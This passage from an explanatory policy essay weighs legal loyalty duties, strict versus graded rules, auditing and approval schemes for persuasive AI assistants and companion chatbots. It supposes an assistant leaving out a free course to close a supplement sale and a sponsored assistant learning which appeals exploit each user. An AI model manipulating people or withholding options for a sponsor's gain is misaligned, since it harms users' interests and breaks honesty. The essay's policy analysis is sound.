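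Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose a similar idea but not a legal duty. They want AI agents to serve people's own goals in seeking knowledge, and they expect a trustworthy agent to be competent, open to being proved wrong and intellectually honest. The supplement pitch would fail this standard if the assistant left out the free course because mentioning it would lose the sale.

It is hard to decide what loyalty requires when the woman's interests are unclear. She may prefer a pill, for example, because she would give up on the exercises. Tarsney's test of informed reflection is one way to decide, but it takes a lot of effort to apply, so a workable law would probably start with clear conflicts of interest, such as secret commissions and rewards for sales.

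Loyalty also suits only some systems. People can reasonably expect it from a health coach or a general assistant. But a campaign bot openly works for a candidate, and a labelled sales agent works for a shop, so it is more realistic to require them to be honest about whom they represent.

### Conditions that favour each approach

A strict rule is the better choice when the possible harm is severe or hard to reverse, few honest services need the practice, and an inspector can see a breach without measuring anyone's reaction. Using a camera to track a customer's pupils during a sales pitch meets the last two conditions, because sales assistants can work without it and an inspector can check whether the software uses the camera feed. Strict rules also work better when operators cannot reliably tell who is vulnerable, as with distress and often with age.

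Graded rules make more sense than strict ones if the same technique does a lot of good, the user knows whose goal the system serves, and mistakes are small and reversible. Most coaching and tutoring by text meets these conditions, and so do labelled suggestions for cheap products that people can return. Graded rules also need an authority with the staff and legal powers to check compliance, because rules that nobody can check are close to voluntary.

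The choice is less clear for a sponsored assistant that learns which appeals work on each adult. Lawmakers can allow it under heavy obligations, and tighten them if harm appears, as long as auditors can rerun its conversations, test it with synthetic profiles and inspect its training rewards. A ban is easier to defend if the operator refuses this access, because nobody outside the company could establish whether the assistant exploits its users.

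Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by forbidding targeted persuasion until an operator shows that it is safe. Brookings' *From Bans to Recalls* proposes a similar rule for companion chatbots, which would need approval before going on the market, as medicines do. But a drug's formula stays the same after approval, while an operator can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt in minutes. The approval would therefore have to cover changes to the sponsor's goal, the training rewards and the use of memory. Otherwise, a company could get approval for a harmless coaching chatbot and then change it to sell products.
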